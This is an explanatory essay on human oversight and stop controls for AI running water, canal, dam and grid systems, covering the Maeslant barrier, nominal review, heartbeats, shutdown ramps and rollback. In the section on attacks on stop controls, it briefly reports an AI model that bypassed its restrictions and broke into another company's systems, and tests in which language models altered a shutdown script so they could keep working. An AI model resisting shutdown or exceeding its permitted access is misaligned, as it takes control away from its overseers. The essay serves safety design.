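Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that case to public review before adopting the system.

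Without a duty to involve people, a deployer might remove them to save money. Even an imperfect check is better than none if it catches some errors and nobody relaxes other safeguards because of it. Green worries that deployers do relax them. For example, a waterworks might widen its AI's pressure range because "an operator approves everything", replacing a fixed limit with a reviewer who may miss most errors.

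Green's examples are government decisions about people, such as whom to release before trial, where the right answer may never be known. At a waterworks, a gauge shows a wrong pump pressure within minutes. The evidence Green demands is therefore easier to provide there than in a court, so a deployer has less excuse for not providing it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system has an accident, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over events. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the aircraft's speed sensors iced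 up, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane.

Operators are sometimes at fault, and someone who can never be held responsible has less reason to be careful. It is fair to hold operators responsible when they had the information, time and authority to decide differently. An operator who had four seconds for each request effectively had none of these, and the blame belongs with whoever set the workload. Deployers should therefore record how many requests were waiting and what the screen showed, as well as who clicked "approve".

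Both critics focus on the operator and the institution. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the people subject to a decision also need a chance to understand, question and reshape it. For a dam, those people would include the residents downstream, and a well-trained reviewer in the control room can't replace them.

### The Maeslant barrier

Dutch engineers made the Maeslant storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam safer by having a computer system called BOS, rather than people, decide whether to close it. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, can close the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a web page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the barrier closes automatically if water is forecast to rise more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres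 near Dordrecht.

Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999) explain the choice in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*. The barrier had to be as reliable as a dike. A failure analysis found that manual control would undermine this because people fail at complex tasks like this one about once in a thousand times, so the software had to fail less often than that.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
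| A person fails at a complex task such as closing the barrier (estimate) | 1 in 1,000 |
| The software fails to close the barrier when necessary (maximum) | 1 in 10,000 |
| The software fails to open it on request (maximum) | 1 in 100,000 |
| The whole barrier fails to close when necessary (legal maximum) | 1 in 100 |

The limit for opening is stricter because water from the Rhine could build up behind closed gates and destroy the barrier. The last figure comes from Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) and covers everything that can stop the gates from closing, including mechanical faults. At one failure in a thousand, human error alone would account for a tenth of the failures this figure allows, while software at its limit would account for a hundredth. The software figures are design requirements, and the barrier closes too rarely to confirm them from experience.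 Waasdorp (2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, also investigated concerns that the official reliability analysis leaves out relevant causes of failure.

The barrier first closed automatically at its normal closing level on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), Rijkswaterstaat's report on the storm, gives the sequence of events. At about 1 a.m. BOS paged the operational team, which was fully assembled two hours later. The port received a first warning at 12.10 p.m. and a request to stop shipping at 4.30 p.m. The gates floated out at 8.10 p.m., exactly when BOS had planned, and rested on the bottom by about 9.30 p.m. They were back in their docks by about 4.30 the next morning.

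BOS controlled the whole closure. The team's job was to supervise it and to step in if BOS seemed about to make a wrong decision or broke down, but neither happened. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) reports that a computer also carried out a closure in November 2007, with almost 20 specialists standing by. However, *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, counts all closures before 2023 as tests or interventions by the barrier's managers.

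More than 19 hours passed between the page and the closure, so several people would have had ample time to approve it. But the engineers chose a computer because they expected it to make fewer mistakes, so having enough time isn't reason enough to require human approval.

Letting staff overrule a very reliable system also carries a risk. In the symbols of the approval formula (p for a wrong decision, d for catching it, f for rejecting a right one), staff reduce the total number of errors only if

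p × d > (1 − p) × f

If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 decisions (p) and staff correct 60% of its errors (d), review reduces errors only if staff wrongly overrule fewer than about 6 in 100,000 right decisions (f). Wrongly overruling one in 1,000 would raise the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. If the AI is wrong once in 100 decisions, f can be as high as 6 in 1,000. The same operator can therefore improve a mediocre system and make an excellent one worse, although the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. This suggests that staff at the barrier should need strong evidence before they overrule BOS, while a complete breakdown of the computer is a much clearer reason to take over.

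Lost skill is a problem at the barrier too. Bakker and colleagues report that staff knowledge is hard to maintain because the barrier is unique, complex and rarely used, and because Rijkswaterstaat struggles to keep young technicians. They built a prototype digital replica that can replay past closures and simulate new ones, partly so that staff can learn from it.

### Formally specified rules and learned models

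The Maeslant case supports using software like BOS, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The engineers described much of its design in formal languages, which use mathematical notation to define exactly what each part must do. They wrote 20,000 lines of these specifications for 450,000 lines of program code. For some parts they used model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a design to find any that break a requirement. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead to it, as slides by Interreg North Sea (2026) explain.

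These methods have limits. Chaudron and colleagues stress that no line of the program code was completely proved correct. Writing the specifications exposed more errors than checking them later. A later verification of a Maeslant control system used only a representative selection of water levels and omitted some combinations of failing pumps and valves. Even a perfect proof would show only that the software follows its rules, and a wrong flood forecast could still lead to a wrong decision.

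A learned model, such as K-water's dosing software, lacks most of this. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusted thousands or millions of numbers until the outputs fitted past data, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Engineers can't tell from those numbers how the model will respond to unfamiliar water. They often have no exact specification to check it against either, because if they could define the right dose for every condition, they wouldn't need to train a model.

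Testing can't easily provide the missing evidence of reliability, because engineers would need about 30,000 independent test cases without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Severe storms and chemical spills are too rare to provide that many cases, and engineers would have to start the tests again after retraining the model. A deployer who cites the Maeslant barrier to justify removing people from decisions by a learned model would therefore need separate evidence that the model is as reliable.

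### Helping reviewers find errors

An approval request should show the consequences of the action and the alternatives to it. For a canal gate, the screen could show the current water level, the age of the reading, the predicted level in two hours with and without the gate change, and the places downstream that the change would affect. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions, a tool that recommends several plans for relieving congested power lines and lets operators choose between them. Having several plans gives operators a reason to compare them instead of simply approving a single recommendation.

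For the most serious actions, reviewers should form a view before they see the AI's proposal. A canal operator, for example, could read the water level from a separate gauge and enter an expected gate opening. The screen would then show the AI's figure and highlight any large difference. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The extra step also takes too long for routine requests.

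To test reviewers, the deployer can mix proposals it knows are wrong with the real ones, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans. Hsu and colleagues suggest using proposals that are wrong in substance but harmless, and having the system intercept them before they take effect. On physical equipment, the checker should hold the list of test proposals and block each one even if a reviewer approves it. Staff should know that tests occur but not when, and the tests should stop during emergencies.

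Inserted errors also keep reviewers alert, which distorts the measurement. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. If 1 in 100 real proposals is wrong and the deployer inserts enough errors to raise the rate to 1 in 10, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in normal work.

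Rotating reviewers limits the time that anyone spends watching a quiet screen and brings in people who haven't got used to the AI's behavior. But a newcomer knows less about the current state of the plant. Researchers at PNNL, an American national laboratory, found that rotating grid operators between stations made it harder for them to manage alarms. They suggest uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm. A written handover of open requests and recent rejections would also help incoming reviewers.

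Scheduled manual operation keeps operators' skills in use. A waterworks could have each operator set the coagulant dose by hand for one shift a month, within the usual limits, and compare the results with what the AI would have done. This loses some savings on those shifts but shows whether operators can still judge a dose. Drills for taking over during a failure serve a different purpose and need their own tests.

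Reviewers also need a protected right to refuse. If a manager counts every rejection as a lost saving, or if rejecting takes a written report while approving takes one click, reviewers will learn to approve. Both answers should take the same effort, and nobody should be penalised for a good-faith refusal that turns out to be unnecessary. The right also depends on a working fallback, such as the old controls. Without one, refusing the AI's proposal leaves the pump uncontrolled.

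### Detecting nominal review

A review is nominal if a person formally approves each action but doesn't really check it. Hsu and colleagues propose four measures that can help detect nominal reviews.

| Measure | Sign of nominal review | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Most approvals come faster than anyone could read the request | The operator was already following the situation |
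| Rejection rate | Almost no rejections in hundreds of requests | Almost all the proposals were right |
| Edit rate | Reviewers never change a proposed value | The form only allows yes or no |
| Detection of inserted errors | Reviewers approve most of them | The inserted errors were harder to spot than real ones |

The deployer should look at the whole distribution of approval times as well as the average. A 200-word request takes about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. If an operator approves nine such requests in 4 seconds each and the tenth after ten minutes because they stepped away, the average is over a minute, even though they approved nine of the requests too quickly to have read them in full.

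The share of inserted errors that reviewers catch is the most informative measure, because the deployer knows the right answer, but it needs a fair number of tests. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 inserted errors, the true rate is probably between 46 and 72 per cent. If they catch 6 of 10, it is probably between about 31 and 83 per cent. A small team may have to combine several months of results, which also makes it harder to single out one operator for blame. The deployer should also count how many good proposals reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every inserted error.

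If the measures are poor, Hsu and colleagues would classify the system by its logs rather than its configuration. When reviewers approve by reflex, the system counts as one that acts by itself and asks for help only when it is unsure. A deployer who follows this approach can't cite the approval step as a safeguard until the results improve, and must narrow the AI's operating limits or return the riskier actions to fallback control. Hsu and colleagues add that a system that acts without approval but can reliably put itself into a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person.

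## Building a stop control that leaves a safe state behind

Putting an AI-controlled system into a safe state takes two operations. Removing the AI's influence over the equipment should take seconds, but bringing the equipment to a condition in which staff can leave it may take minutes or hours. A single button that cuts all power does both at once and can itself cause harm, for example by dropping hundreds of megawatts from a grid.

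### Four things a "kill switch" can stop

| What stops | Who can usually stop it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model, at its developer | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Copies on other computers; commands the AI has already sent |
| The agent's process | The deployer's IT staff | Other agents that it started; queued commands; a program that restarts it automatically |
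| The agent's credentials and network links | The deployer | Commands that a local controller has already accepted |
| The agent's commands to equipment | The deployer's control engineers | The equipment, at its last setpoint |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several AI models had taken unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises organisations to keep the ability to "pull the plug" on an agent at any moment. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that ending the AI's process may not be enough. The organisation may also need to restrict network access quickly and cut the link between the agent and the computers that run its model.

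The advice covers AI agents in general but leaves a gap for agents that control equipment, because a command that a controller has already accepted still runs after the agent is stopped. Gulf News makes a similar point about payments. Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, and a dashboard that shows no activity can give the impression that the problem is over.

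A utility mainly needs to be able to revoke the AI's credentials, cut its network links and block its commands. It can do all three without outside help because it owns the accounts, the network and the controllers. These measures work whatever the AI is doing, and nobody has to understand the fault first.

A utility cannot control a shutdown at the developer, which can remove a service the utility relies on. In 2026 the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, this cut off British users without warning. A waterworks that used one of these models to plan its pumping would have lost access to it that day, for a reason unrelated to its plant.

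The NCSC's advice includes a four-level scale for restricting an agent's network access. At the strictest level, the model runs on the organisation's own computers with no outside connection. A utility that chose this level would also be protected from a shutdown at the developer, though it would have to maintain the model itself. The developer couldn't stop the model remotely, so the utility's own stop control would be the only one.

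Many organisations lack a stop control they know works. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the software company that ran the survey, sells security products, and the figure isn't specific to utilities.

### Stopping an AI that controls a canal gate

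Suppose an AI controls the gates of an irrigation canal. In the evening it stores the night's gate movements in the local controllers. At 11 p.m. it starts opening one gate from 30 to 60 per cent, although the water downstream is already high. The canal will overflow in 40 minutes. A good stop control would work through six steps.

1. **Detect the fault.** A level gauge shows 10 centimetres more water than the plan predicted, and the checker raises an alarm. The alarm level has to be well below the top of the bank. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after the incidents of summer 2026 that detection after the fact "will not be enough".
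2. **Block new commands.** The checker refuses everything from the AI's account. This has to come before the queue is cleared, because an AI that still had access could refill the queue as fast as staff emptied it.
3. **Cancel queued commands.** Staff delete the gate movements planned for 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. from the local controllers. They also clear any messages waiting in the radio link, which might otherwise deliver them hours later. If every command carries an expiry time, one that staff overlook will lapse by itself.
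4. **Hold or ramp.** The gate has reached 45 per cent. Holding it there would still let too much water through, and slamming it shut would send a wave back up the canal. The controller therefore returns it to 30 per cent over 15 minutes.
5. **Hand over to fallback control.** A conventional controller takes over the gate and adjusts it to keep the water level steady.
6. **Confirm the result.** Operators check the gate's position sensor and a level gauge that the AI didn't use.

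If detection takes five minutes, blocking and cancelling take two, and the gate takes 15 to return, the gate is back at 30 per cent after 22 minutes. That leaves 18 minutes to spare, but the level may keep rising because water already past the gate is still travelling. The operators need to know how much of a rise to expect, or they might think the stop has failed and close more gates, which could flood the canal upstream.

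Joo and Kim's tests showed that the AI's own report can't serve as confirmation. A log without new commands shows that the AI has stopped sending them, but it doesn't confirm that the gate has moved either.

### Heartbeat signals

An AI can also stop because its computer crashes or its network link fails. Engineers detect this with a heartbeat, a short message that the AI's software sends at fixed intervals. If the messages stop arriving, the local controller switches to fallback control.

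The number of missed messages that triggers the switch affects how often the plant has unnecessary handovers and how quickly the controller detects a real failure. Suppose the software sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. If one missed message triggers a handover, the plant will have about nine unnecessary handovers a day. If it takes three in a row, random losses will cause one about every 300 years, but the controller will need about 30 seconds to detect a real failure. Actual networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the engineers should measure how long the gaps last before they choose the number.

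A heartbeat shows only that some part of the software is running. If one part sends the heartbeat and another calculates the setpoints, the calculation can freeze while the heartbeat continues. The heartbeat should therefore come from the loop that calculates the setpoints, and include a counter and the time of the latest sensor reading.

A heartbeat can also run from the stop control to the checker, which then passes the AI's commands only while it receives this permission signal. A cut cable or a dead battery therefore blocks the AI. Safety engineers prefer this arrangement because a broken stop control could otherwise leave nobody able to stop the AI. However, every fault in the cable also causes a false stop.

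### Smooth handover

When fallback control takes over, its first command should normally match the AI's last one. Many conventional controllers calculate a valve opening as

u = K × e + I

where e is the gap between the target level and the measured level, K determines how strongly the controller reacts to it, and I is a correction that the controller has built up from past gaps. If the controller has been idle for months, I is out of date.

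Suppose the AI has left the inlet valve of a water tank at 55 per cent, the level is 0.2 metres below target, and K is 10 percentage points per metre. If the old value of I is 28, the controller's first command is 2 + 28, or 30 per cent. The valve would close by almost half at the moment of handover, although the tank needs more water. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller follow the AI's output and recalculate I from it:

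I = 55 − 10 × 0.2 = 53

The first command is then 55 per cent, and the controller corrects the level gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

A smooth handover also keeps the AI's last setting, even if it was wrong. If 55 per cent was the reason for the stop, fallback control starts from a bad setting and may take a long time to correct it. After a suspected fault, the controller should instead move at a fixed rate towards the last setting that independent sensors showed to be good. The stop control therefore has to pass on the reason for the stop, or at least whether the AI stopped sending commands or sent a bad one.

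### Stop categories and safe states

Machine builders have long distinguished between kinds of stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Example on a spraying drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate loss of power to the moving parts | The spray pump switches off |
| 1 | A controlled stop, then loss of power | The drone lands, then its rotors switch off |
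| 2 | A controlled stop, with the power left on | The drone hovers |

Under the standard, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Resetting it may allow the machine to be restarted but must not itself restart it. The same rule suits an AI, which shouldn't regain control just because somebody has released the button.

One category is rarely enough for a whole system. The drone's pump, for example, should stop at once, but a category 0 stop of its rotors would drop it on whatever is below. The standard is also only a partial guide to infrastructure, because a saw is usually safe once it stands still, but a waterworks has to keep running after its AI has been stopped. The table gives typical safe states, which a deployer would have to adapt to its own site.

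| System | What "everything off" could do | Typical safe state | When this state stops being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fleet | Remove a large amount of power from the grid in an instant | Output ramped to zero; automatic response to grid frequency still on | The grid has no other power to replace it |
| Treatment plant | Leave a city without water, or let undosed water through | Steady flow, with conventional dosing in proportion to it | The river water changes and nobody adjusts the dose |
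| Dam gate | Leave the gate stuck halfway | Gate held still, under local level control | A flood arrives and the gate must open |
| Irrigation canal | Trap moving water behind closed gates until it overflows | Inflow reduced; gates under local level control; overflow channel open | The overflow channel fills up |
| Spraying drone | Drop the drone | Nozzles closed at once; drone lands at a chosen spot | The battery is too low to reach the spot |
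| Fish farm | Stop the aerators, so that the fish suffocate | Feeding off; aerators and oxygen alarms on | The backup power runs out |

Every safe state in the table has a time limit. A fixed coagulant dose may be safe for a day while the river is clear, but for less than an hour after a storm. The deployer should record how long each state remains safe under bad conditions and who will arrive before that time runs out. Two hours of backup power isn't a safe state for a fish farm if the nearest technician is three hours away.

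### Why 600 megawatts of batteries shouldn't stop at once

Suppose an AI controls batteries that together supply 600 megawatts to a grid, and an operator stops them. In the first column of figures, the batteries disconnect immediately, and in the second, they reduce their output by 60 megawatts a minute.

| Time after the stop | Power to replace after disconnection | Power to replace during the ramp |
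|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 600 MW | 1 MW |
| 1 minute | 600 MW | 60 MW |
| 5 minutes | 600 MW | 300 MW |
| 10 minutes | 600 MW | 600 MW |

When a grid loses power, its frequency falls, because the rotating machines in power stations slow down as they make up the difference. If P is the lost power, f the normal frequency and E the energy stored in the rotating machines, the frequency at first falls each second by

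P × f / (2 × E)

On a medium-sized 50-hertz grid with 50,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing 600 megawatts would make the frequency fall by 0.3 hertz a second. If nothing responded, the frequency would take just over three seconds to reach 49 hertz, where many European grids start to disconnect customers. The ramp would remove about 3 megawatts in that time.

Grids keep fast reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, so this grid would probably survive. The danger is greater if another power station has just failed and the reserves are already in use. An AI is also likely to meet conditions outside its training at such times.

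The ramp has drawbacks. The batteries need enough charge left to supply another 50 megawatt-hours during those ten minutes. With only 20 megawatt-hours, they could ramp for no more than four minutes, at 150 megawatts a minute. If the AI's mistake is overloading a power line, ten more minutes could damage it, so the line's protective relay must still be able to disconnect it at once, and operators may need a faster ramp for the batteries nearest to it. For equipment that can only be on or off, operators can approximate a ramp by stopping sites in turn, for example ten sites of 60 megawatts at one-minute intervals.

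Data centres provide real evidence of what sudden disconnection does to a grid. Because they consume power rather than supply it, the grid is left with too much when they drop off. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports numerous such events since 2022 that planning studies had failed to predict, in both the eastern North American and Texas grids. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) explains that in some of them, more than 1,000 megawatts of demand disappeared within seconds, about as fast as when a large generator fails. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), NERC warns that drops above a certain size can contribute to cascading outages in anything from a few cycles of the alternating current to a few seconds.

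Many large computing sites are sensitive to voltage and have cut their demand during faults that the grid cleared normally. In a July 2024 event investigated by NERC, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power after a series of voltage dips on one line. Some sites switched over after the third dip within a minute. No kill switch caused these events. Each site's equipment protection worked as designed, but the combined loss of demand disturbed the grid. A stop control that disconnects many batteries on the same signal could also disturb the grid.

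NERC's May 2026 alert suggests what a battery operator should tell the grid operator about its stop control. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asks grid planners to find out how fast each computing site can raise and lower its demand, in megawatts per minute, and at what voltage and after what delay it would reconnect. It also asks them to identify credible cases in which many sites drop off together. None of this is mandatory, and it concerns only computing sites, but the same figures would describe a stop control well. The reconnection delay matters because, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026) points out, large loads can cause similar problems when they reconnect. A battery fleet that stops gradually should therefore restart gradually too.

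### Who may stop the AI

In May 2026, the NCSC advised teams to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx adds, in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, that this person must be able to act immediately, "without a meeting".

At a plant, it is easier to decide who may use a stop control if there are two separate ones. The first switches the plant from the AI to fallback control. Any operator on shift should be allowed to use it without asking, because the plant keeps running and loses only some savings. The second stops the equipment, and should be reserved for the people who were allowed to do that before the AI arrived. Restarting the AI should have stricter rules than stopping it, because somebody first has to find out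 what went wrong.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut off AI built into purchased software. A vendor may notice a fault in its model before any customer does, so it is reasonable to let the vendor withdraw the AI. But the vendor shouldn't be able to stop the pumps, because it doesn't know whether the town needs the water to fight a fire.

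Software can react faster than any of these people, but experts are wary of automatic responses. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC advises organisations to identify the lowest-risk cyber defence actions and automate those. He adds that more research is needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action in operational technology can be as disruptive as the attack.

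How cautious to be depends on what a false stop costs. If q is the chance that an alarm is genuine, C the cost of an unnecessary stop and H the harm that a necessary one prevents, an automatic stop is worthwhile on average when

q > C / (C + H)

Suppose a malfunctioning AI would do $20,000 of damage at a pumping station. An unnecessary handover to fallback control costs $200 in lost savings, so an automatic handover is worthwhile if more than 1 per cent of alarms are genuine. An unnecessary shutdown of the whole station costs $50,000, so an automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if more than 71 per cent are genuine.

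Few alarms would meet the higher threshold. If the AI malfunctions on one day in 1,000, and the alarm catches 99 per cent of malfunctions but also sounds on 1 per cent of normal days, only about 9 per cent of alarms are genuine. The station should let this alarm trigger a handover automatically, but a person or the separate safety system should decide whether to shut down. This result depends on a reliable fallback. If fallback control fails in one handover out of 50, and each failure costs $50,000, the threshold for an automatic handover rises from 1 to about 6 per cent.

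The formula leaves out how false stops affect operators. After ten unnecessary handovers, they may switch off the trigger or ignore the next alarm.

When a person has to judge the alarm, the stop control needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. For its most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to Gulf News. Pausing by default is sensible when a pause is harmless. On the canal that overflows in 40 minutes, waiting 30 minutes would leave too little time for the gate to return, so the handover should come before the investigation.

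### Attacks on the stop control

An attacker who wants to disrupt a utility may find its stop control more useful than its AI. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that a cyber attack, possibly by hackers linked to Iran, shut down a small power plant in August 2026. The shutdown alone was enough to do harm, and a stop control gives an attacker a ready-made way to cause one.

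Solar inverters show how this could work on a large scale. Many connect to their manufacturer over the internet for monitoring and software updates, and the manufacturer can often switch them off through the same connection. In May 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. It couldn't establish how many had stopped. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, and may not have been an attack, but the owners still lost the use of their equipment.

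An outsider might also be able to use such connections. In March 2025 Forescout published 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three large manufacturers, some of which could have let an attacker take over many inverters. A study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe concluded that control of 3 gigawatts of inverter capacity, equivalent to 600,000 homes at 5 kilowatts each, could have significant consequences for the European grid. It also found that more than a dozen manufacturers each control more than that.

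A stop control is difficult to protect because an attacker can either press it or disable it. Requiring two people and two passwords makes it harder to press, but slows down an operator in an emergency. A sensible compromise is to give more protection to controls that can stop more systems. A physical switch at one pumping station can work without a password, since an intruder would have to be on site and could stop only that station's AI. A remote command that stops a whole fleet should need two people.

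The ramp also needs to be in each battery's own controller, not in the central software that sends the stop command. That way, an intruder who presses the button for the 600-megawatt fleet starts the same ten-minute ramp as an operator would, and the grid's staff have time to respond. The controller should accept changes to the ramp only from someone on site, so that the intruder can't remove it first.

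The AI must not be able to reach the stop control. IT Brew raises this problem when discussing the OpenAI model that bypassed its restrictions in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some language models altered a script that would have shut them down, so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Those tests were artificial, and a dosing model that returns one number cannot do anything similar. For an agent with general tools, the stop control should be on a separate network or be a physical relay that interrupts the line carrying the agent's commands.

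Credentials that expire are a useful backup. If the AI's access lapses every hour unless a separate system renews it, an attacker who disables the stop control can prolong that access by at most an hour, provided the renewal system still works and staff can block renewal. If the renewal system fails, the AI will also lose access, so fallback control has to be ready for that.

### Objections to a universal switch

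Some security specialists think an AI kill switch is impractical. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, tells IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point argues in ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns in the same article that work which depends on a model could stop overnight if the switch is used too readily. In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) prefers containment. Most of these critics work for companies that sell other security products, but finding every copy of a model is difficult.

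Several bills in the US Congress would require AI developers to build a kill switch. In the UK, Lord Clement-Jones has proposed emergency powers that would let the government shut down data centres as well, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Given NERC's findings, switching off a gigawatt of data centres at once could cause a grid disturbance, so the government would need to agree with the grid operator beforehand how gradually to shut them down.

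Barlet's warning applies to a single plant too, because operators can't safely stop a model that a waterworks needs in order to run. Mark Boost, chief executive of the cloud company Civo, makes a related argument that the UK's reliance on foreign technology companies gives them an effective kill switch over national infrastructure. In both cases, the remedy for a utility is to keep working conventional controls and staff who can use them.

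The objection about finding every copy is much weaker at a plant, because its engineers need to know only how a command can reach their own pumps and valves, not how many copies of the model exist elsewhere. Rebholz himself recommends this local approach, in which organisations control their own agents and keep others from getting in. The inventory lists most of these routes, though engineers can easily miss AI inside a device they bought for another purpose. They can find missed routes by blocking the known ones during a planned drill and checking whether any equipment still responds to the AI.

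## Rolling back an action and deciding who may order it

When operators stop the AI on the irrigation canal and return the gate to 30 per cent, the extra water is already flowing downstream. Stopping the AI and rolling back what it did are therefore separate jobs. Before an accident, the deployer needs to work out which effects its staff could reverse and whose orders they would follow.

### Settings, physical states and living systems

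| What staff want to restore | How they do it | Typical time | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and settings | Load a saved version; re-enter old setpoints | Seconds to hours | Nobody saved the old version |
| A physical state, such as a tank level | Refill, drain, recharge or flush | Minutes to months | Too little water or power |
| A living system | Remove the cause, then replant, restock or wait | Years to centuries | The species is gone, or the ecosystem has settled into a different state |

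Restoring software doesn't always reverse its effects, even on computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows machines and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Many could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Living systems are the hardest to restore because nobody has a saved copy of a river.

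### A gate that releases 20 cubic metres a second

Suppose an AI wrongly opens a reservoir gate, releasing 20 cubic metres of water a second. If staff close the gate after 15 minutes, the reservoir has lost 18,000 cubic metres. At a net inflow of 2 cubic metres a second, it needs 2.5 hours to replace that water.

| Staff close the gate after | Water lost | Time to refill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2,400 m³ | 20 minutes |
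| 15 minutes | 18,000 m³ | 2.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 72,000 m³ | 10 hours |

Each minute of delay adds ten minutes of refilling, because water leaves ten times as fast as it returns. In a dry month with a net inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a second, the reservoir would take 25 hours to refill after the 15-minute release.

Refilling the reservoir doesn't undo the flooding downstream. Even the two-minute release could knock over someone standing in the river.

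A similar accident happened at Cleveland Dam near Vancouver on 1 October 2020. The dam had an automated control system but, as far as published accounts show, no AI. During maintenance, the spillway gate unexpectedly started to lower, releasing water. According to Johnstone (2024), in *Dam Failure Case Study*, the water reached people within minutes, with no public warning, and swept at least five downstream. One person died, and searchers never recovered the body of a second. Metro Vancouver, which owns the dam, attributes the release mainly to human error in programming the gate's control system (*Cleveland Dam Updates*, 2023). A consultant who surveyed the river for stranded fish found none.

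### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets the effect of an earlier action that staff cannot reverse. In *Sagas* (1987), a paper on databases, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of a long job with a second step that offsets it. If the job fails partway, the computer runs the offsetting steps in reverse order.

Undoing actions in reverse order can be wrong in a water system. Suppose an AI opens an upstream canal gate and then a downstream one to pass the extra flow along. Staff should close the upstream gate first, because if they close the downstream gate while water is still coming in through the upstream one, the canal between them could overflow.

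The timing of a rollback also matters. Suppose water from the faulty reservoir gate takes an hour to reach the junction with another river, and water from a second dam, on that other river, takes 30 minutes. If the second dam is releasing at least 20 cubic metres a second and has room to store 18,000 cubic metres, its operators can cancel the surge below the junction by holding back 20 cubic metres a second for 15 minutes. They have to start 30 minutes after the wrong release began.

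If they start ten minutes late, the surge passes the junction between minutes 60 and 75, but the reduction arrives between minutes 70 and 85. The river then runs 20 cubic metres a second too high for ten minutes and, five minutes later, too low by the same amount for ten minutes, which could strand fish. Real surges spread out as they travel, so engineers would need a river model to plan the reduction. The plan also doesn't protect people between the first dam and the junction.

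### Making changes easier to reverse

A known good configuration is a complete set of software and settings under which the plant has run properly. For an AI system it includes the model version, the model's instructions, sensor calibration, alarm limits, account permissions and the programs in the local controllers. Saving only the model isn't enough, because if an older model takes tank levels in metres and a new gauge sends centimetres, the model will read 3 metres as 300.

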